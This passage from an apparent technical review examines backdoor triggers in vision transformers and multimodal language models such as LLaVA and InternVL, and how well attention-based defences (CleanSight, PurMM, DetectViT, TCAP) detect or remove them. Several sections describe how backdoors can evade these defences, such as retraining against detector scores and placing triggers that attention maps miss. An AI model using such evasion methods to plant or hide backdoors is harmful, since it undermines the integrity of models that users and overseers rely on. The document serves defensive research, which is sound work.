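A false alarm does less harm here than in a system that rejects images, because the model still answers the question, though the answer may be less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed tokens from every input without checking it first, the score on clean VQAv2 questions fell from 62.6 to 52.5 in the model with a BadNets backdoor. The default threshold for removing a token is only 0.0001. A head that spread 6% of its attention evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens would exceed that threshold at every token, so CleanSight probably removes far more than the trigger.

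Turning on detection usually had little effect on performance on clean inputs. One exception was a model backdoored with VLOOD, an attack designed for multimodal language models. The model's score on clean OKVQA questions fell from 66.5 to 53.3.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor works through attention. They left the trigger in the image but gradually evened out the attention on the image tokens. The attack stopped working once the attention was completely even. Because the trigger still received an equal share of attention, this is good evidence that the backdoor in LLaVA depends on concentrated attention and not just on the trigger's presence.

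This result may not carry over to ordinary vision transformers, because the backdoor is in a different part of the model. In most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attacker trained only the adapter between the image encoder and the language model. Because this left the encoder unchanged, DetectViT could detect only the effect of the trigger's pixels on the encoder's attention, as with the other attacks of this kind.

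*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) removes suspicious tokens from every image without first flagging triggered ones. For each layer, it averages the attention over heads, computes how much each image token receives from the tokens after it and sorts the image tokens into clusters. It selects the cluster with the highest average attention. Because triggers attract attention mainly in the deeper half of the model, a token selected in a shallow layer stays selected only if it or an adjacent token is also selected in a deeper layer. PurMM then sets the selected tokens to zero and runs the model again.

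Jiang and colleagues tested PurMM against a trigger that was a black square in the centre of the image, one sixteenth as wide and as high as the image. The table gives the attack success and clean accuracy, in per cent, before and after PurMM was applied, on two sets of questions about images.

| Model and dataset | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 99.55 → 0.84 | 87.26 → 84.63 |
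| LLaVA, IconQA | 84.40 → 4.04 | 82.30 → 80.07 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.47 → 8.53 | 97.92 → 90.33 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 93.07 → 31.52 | 97.21 → 93.94 |

In LLaVA, removing the tokens usually restored the right answer as well. The model answered 0.35% of triggered ScienceQA questions correctly before the defence and 83.94% afterwards. But every image, including clean ones, has a cluster with the highest attention, so PurMM always removes some tokens. Accuracy on clean images therefore fell by 2 to 8 points, the same kind of loss that blacking out part of every image causes. PurMM is also designed only for triggers in a small region.

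The weaker results on InternVL may be partly due to averaging over heads. Liu and colleagues, whose TCAP method uses attention to filter poisoned examples out of fine-tuning data, found that only a few heads respond clearly to a trigger. When they averaged over all heads instead of selecting these few, TCAP's F1 score on blended overlays fell from 95–99 to 15–43. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, on a scale from 0 to 100. Zhang and colleagues also found that separate ratios for each head worked better than an average.

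*Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a later study of data filtering, reports weaker results for attention as a signal. A detector that used only the attention from when the model generated the first word of its answer, averaged over the heads of the last layer, had an F1 score of 0 on BadNets patches in Qwen3-VL. Tracking attention over the first five words raised the score to 49.8. Adding tests of how the answer changed without the image or the text, and a comparison with clean examples, raised it to 90.9. CleanSight detects BadNets patches from a single step, but it uses separate heads in the middle layers, which probably explains much of the difference.

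The same study found that TCAP was much less effective than Liu and colleagues had reported. When InternVL2.5 was retrained on ScienceQA data filtered with TCAP, the blended attack still succeeded 41.1% of the time, compared with 0.15% in the original paper. The training set-ups may differ, but a gap this large is a reason to be cautious about CleanSight's near-perfect results, which also come from its developers.

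## When attention maps miss the trigger or mark the wrong patch

To remove a trigger, and not just flag the image, a defender needs an attention map that shows where the trigger is. The map is little help if the trigger has no particular location or draws little attention. It can also mark the wrong patch, because the most-attended patch is sometimes empty background, even on clean images.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

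A perfect attention map of a whole-image trigger would be equally bright everywhere, so it couldn't show which region to cover. Subramanya and colleagues tested blocking against WaNet, which warps the whole image. When they covered the brightest region with a black square, the attack succeeded only 3.6 percentage points less often than when they covered a random region. That is a difference of 18 attacks over 500 images, and some of it could be chance. The square hides only 1.8% of the image and leaves the rest of the warp intact.

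The same defence did better against a blended picture of Hello Kitty. Subramanya and colleagues report that it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 65.2%. The drop amounts to 52 of 250 images, or about a quarter of the successful attacks, compared with 14% for WaNet and 73% for the hidden-trigger patch. The effect is surprisingly large for such a small square. In the BackdoorIDS experiment, a computed overlay kept working until the masks covered about half of it.

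One possible reason is that a few parts of the cartoon, such as its outlines, carry most of the signal. Another is that the attack barely succeeded on many images, so any disturbance would have stopped it. Covering a random region would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports that control only for WaNet.

### Triggers that attract little attention

A trigger can also have a definite location without standing out in the attention map. The white square that straddled four image patches worked on 91% of images in DeiT-T, but it barely changed Yuan and colleagues' attention map. Wang and colleagues built a backdoor that still succeeded 99.93% of the time after the most-attended patch was masked.

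Trying to evade an attention-based defence can make the model less accurate or the attack less successful, however. Huang and colleagues retrained two patch backdoors, BadViT and BadCLIP, with a penalty on both of DetectViT's scores. DetectViT still flagged every triggered image in the BadViT model, whose accuracy on clean images fell from 83% to 41%. BadCLIP evaded detection, but its success rate fell from almost 100% to 15%.

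Both attacks started from triggers computed for the attack, and BadViT's was computed to draw attention. The results therefore suggest that such triggers are hard to disguise, but not that every backdoor has to disturb attention. Huang and colleagues mention Wang's backdoor in their review of earlier work, but it is not one of the nine attacks they used to test DetectViT.

### Peaks on empty background

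Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found sharp peaks in the attention maps of unpoisoned vision transformers, often on plain background. They traced the peaks to a small number of tokens whose output vectors were about ten times as long as those of other tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained without labels, 2.37% of tokens were of this kind. These tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training.

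These high-norm tokens mostly sit on patches that look very much like their neighbours, so the network loses little if it discards what they show. To find out what the tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens. The models could identify a normal token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's only 22.8% of the time. On a dataset of aircraft types, models classified 79.1% of images correctly from one high-norm token, compared with 17.1% from one normal token. They conclude that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

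Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the work on more models. The table combines the two studies.

| Model family | Trained on | Sizes with high-norm tokens | Sizes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | Labeled images | Small to Huge | None found |
| OpenCLIP | Images with captions | Base to Giant | None found |
| DINOv2 | Unlabeled images | Large to Giant | Small, Base |
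| DINO | Unlabeled images | None found | Small, Base |

Model size alone does not explain the effect, which Darcet and colleagues had linked to large models. Baxevanakis and colleagues found at least as many high-norm tokens in the Base version of OpenCLIP as in the much larger Huge version. They also found that some patches in DINOv2-L dominated the attention map without having unusually high norms. A defender who discarded every high-norm token would therefore still be left with some misleading peaks.

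Neither study tested the original ViT-Base or the first DeiT models, which most of the backdoor experiments used. DeiT-III is a later training recipe for the same kind of network, so similar peaks are plausible in the earlier models. They are also likely in the CLIP encoders that BadCLIP and BadVision attack, since OpenCLIP follows CLIP's method.

Such peaks already cause trouble for a related task, finding objects in photographs without labels. LOST does this using a network's internal features. When Darcet and colleagues removed the high-norm tokens, LOST's score on a standard set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1.

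### What a sink does to a rule that blocks the hottest patch

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many other tokens, whatever the image shows. Suppose that in one head a sink has an attention score of 6, a one-patch trigger has a score of 5, and the other 194 image patches have scores of 0. The softmax then gives the sink 54% of the attention and the trigger 20%. The trigger gets about 39 times the share it would get if attention were spread evenly, but a rule that covers the patch with the most attention would cover the sink instead of the trigger.

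Covering the sink could help the attack. If the sink's score drops to 0 and nothing else changes, the trigger's share of attention rises from 20% to 43%. If another plain patch becomes the sink, the trigger's share stays at about 20%. The black square is also plain, so the new sink could form there.

Research on vision-language models suggests that the milder outcome is more likely. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that when a sink among the image tokens is removed, its attention moves to a sink in the text rather than to the object in question, and the model's answers hardly change. An ordinary vision transformer has no text, but its class token can also act as a sink.

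Whether the attention map misses the trigger or marks the wrong patch, the trigger remains in place. In the MNIST model that Weng and colleagues studied, cutting off attention to a single wrong token hardly ever stopped the attack.

How much a sink misleads a defender also depends on the map. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of sink that look the same in an attention map. The first kind has a value vector close to zero. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute can put its attention there and pass on almost nothing. The second kind, which they call a broadcast sink, has a value vector of normal size and adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to it.

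A gradient-weighted map should give little weight to sinks with near-zero value vectors, because it accounts for those vectors. In DINOv2-G, Fesser and colleagues found that value vectors in these sinks were less than a fifth of the normal length. If the sink in the example had a value vector exactly a fifth of the normal length, it would score 0.54 × 0.2, or about 0.11, and the trigger would score 0.20, assuming both vectors were equally aligned with the chosen class. The map would then mark the trigger, whereas raw attention and rollout would mark the sink.

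The gradient gives no such protection against broadcast sinks, which Fesser and colleagues found mostly in deeper layers. *When Attention Betrays* reports that triggers also draw most attention in those layers.

Smoothing the map also helps. Subramanya and colleagues summed the heatmap over a window with an area of about 3.5 image patches. If the trigger fills that window evenly, an isolated sink scores higher only if it is roughly 3.5 times as bright as each trigger patch. Their defence is therefore less likely to select a sink than a rule that picks the single hottest patch from raw attention.

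A defender might not notice that the rule keeps covering empty background, because this barely affects accuracy on clean images. In the WaNet test, accuracy on clean source images was 63.2% without blocking and 63.4% with the brightest region covered. A small loss of clean accuracy therefore doesn't show that the map finds triggers.

### Removing the sinks first

To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues train the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The network stores information in the registers instead of in background patches, and a map of the image patches leaves them out. One register was enough to remove the visible peaks, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same or rose slightly with four registers.

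A defender who has downloaded a trained model can't easily retrain it. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by editing, at inference time, the activations of the neurons that create high-norm tokens.

Other remedies can make the map worse. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists gated attention among the ways to prevent sinks, since a gate lets a head switch off its output directly. When Fesser and colleagues trained a large vision transformer with gates, the near-zero sinks disappeared, but broadcast sinks, which a gradient-weighted map cannot be expected to filter out, rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. None of these papers tests whether removing sinks makes triggers easier to find.

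### Has anyone measured sinks in backdoored models?

No published study seems to have measured attention sinks directly in a backdoored vision transformer. The closest evidence comes from the DetectViT tests, where the attention heads in all three models with patch backdoors agreed closely even on clean images. A sink shared by all the heads would produce this agreement, but so would a shared focus on the main object, and Huang and colleagues do not report which patches the heads attended to most.

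A result on text triggers suggests that a trigger might displace a sink instead of competing with it. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) studied backdoors triggered by a nonsense word in the text input of a vision-language model. In the clean model, attention concentrated on the start-of-text token, a typical sink, but during backdoor training this concentration shifted to the trigger word.

Image triggers may not behave the same way, because a text sink has a fixed position, while sinks in images can form on many different background patches. If they do, the patch with the most attention would usually be the right one to block. To test this, researchers could run triggered images through public backdoored models and record how often the trigger ranks first in each type of map.

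### Unknown size and several triggers

Blocking also requires the defender to guess the trigger's size. Subramanya and colleagues varied the size of the black square but not the trigger. A 30 by 30 square can cover at most a quarter of a 60 by 60 trigger and 9% of a 100 by 100 one. A square large enough to cover a 60 by 60 trigger hides 7% of every image, four times as much as the 30 by 30 square.

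A single square also works poorly against a trigger split into several patches. TrojViT uses such a trigger, and Huang and colleagues note that the patch positions differ from image to image. A 30 by 30 square can completely cover only one patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so most of a nine-patch trigger would remain visible. The defender could repeat the procedure, but each repeat would require running the network again and hiding more of the image, and the defender would have to decide when to stop. Flagging the image avoids these problems, and DetectViT detected about nine in ten of TrojViT's triggered images.

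### Networks without a class token

Some transformers have no class token whose attention a defender could map. Swin, for example, computes attention within small windows of the image, shifts the windows between layers and averages all the final tokens to make its prediction. Baxevanakis and colleagues obtained attention maps for Swin by averaging the attention each token receives from all the others, across all heads.

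In a network with windows, such a map gives every window of 49 tokens the same total attention, 49, whether or not it contains a trigger, because each token distributes a total of 1 within its own window. A trigger can still stand out from its neighbours in the window. The map also weights every token equally, whereas a class-token map shows what reaches the prediction.

High-norm tokens occur in these networks too, but in Swin they form clusters on meaningful parts of the image instead of isolated points on the background. Baxevanakis and colleagues could reconstruct an image patch slightly better from Swin's high-norm tokens than from its normal ones, the reverse of the result for DINOv2. A filter designed to remove background sinks in an ordinary vision transformer might therefore remove useful content in Swin.

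Swin transformers can also be backdoored. Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned a small Swin on Tiny ImageNet with BadNets and WaNet triggers, using the average over all tokens in place of the class token's vector. The BadNets backdoor behaved as it did in DeiT-S, and changes to the averaged vector worked only in the last few layers. They did not test whether an attention map could locate the trigger.

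ResMLP has no attention, so attention-based maps cannot be used on it. Subramanya and colleagues left ResMLP out of their localization experiment because they knew of no reliable heatmap method for it.

### Natural features as triggers

An attacker can also use something that occurs naturally in photographs as the trigger, instead of adding a pattern. Suppose a backdoored model labels any street scene with a red umbrella "taxi". A map for "taxi" might highlight the umbrella, and covering it would change the answer, just as covering the highlighted car would in a photograph of a real taxi. To recognize the backdoor, the defender would need to know that umbrellas are not evidence of taxis, which the map does not show. If the trigger is a type of lighting or weather, there may be no single place to highlight.

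### What each map can be expected to show

In the table, "measured" means an experiment used that map, or a defence based on it, with that type of image. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the map works or from results with other maps. The first three maps are for vision transformers, and Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks.

| Trigger | Class-token attention, one layer | Rollout | Gradient-weighted rollout | Grad-CAM |
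|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visible patch | Some extra attention, amount varies (inferred) | Some extra attention (inferred) | Usually marks it (measured) | Often marks it (measured) |
| Attention-optimized patch | Strong peak in nearly all heads (measured) | Strong peak (inferred) | Unreliable, blocking mostly failed on ImageNet (measured) | No special peak (inferred) |
| Whole-image trigger | No single peak, but heads may differ sharply (measured) | No single peak (inferred) | Marks a region, but blocking it helps only partly (measured) | No region that contains the whole trigger (inferred) |
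| Patch trigger that leaves attention nearly unchanged | No unusual peak (inferred) | No unusual peak (inferred) | May not mark it (inferred) | Could still mark it (inferred) |
| Natural feature | Looks like a normal map (inferred) | Looks like a normal map (inferred) | May mark the feature, but not as suspicious (inferred) | May mark the feature, but not as suspicious (inferred) |
| None (clean image) | Peaks on objects or, in many models, on empty background (measured) | Similar peaks (inferred) | Fewer background peaks (inferred) | Peaks mostly on objects (inferred) |
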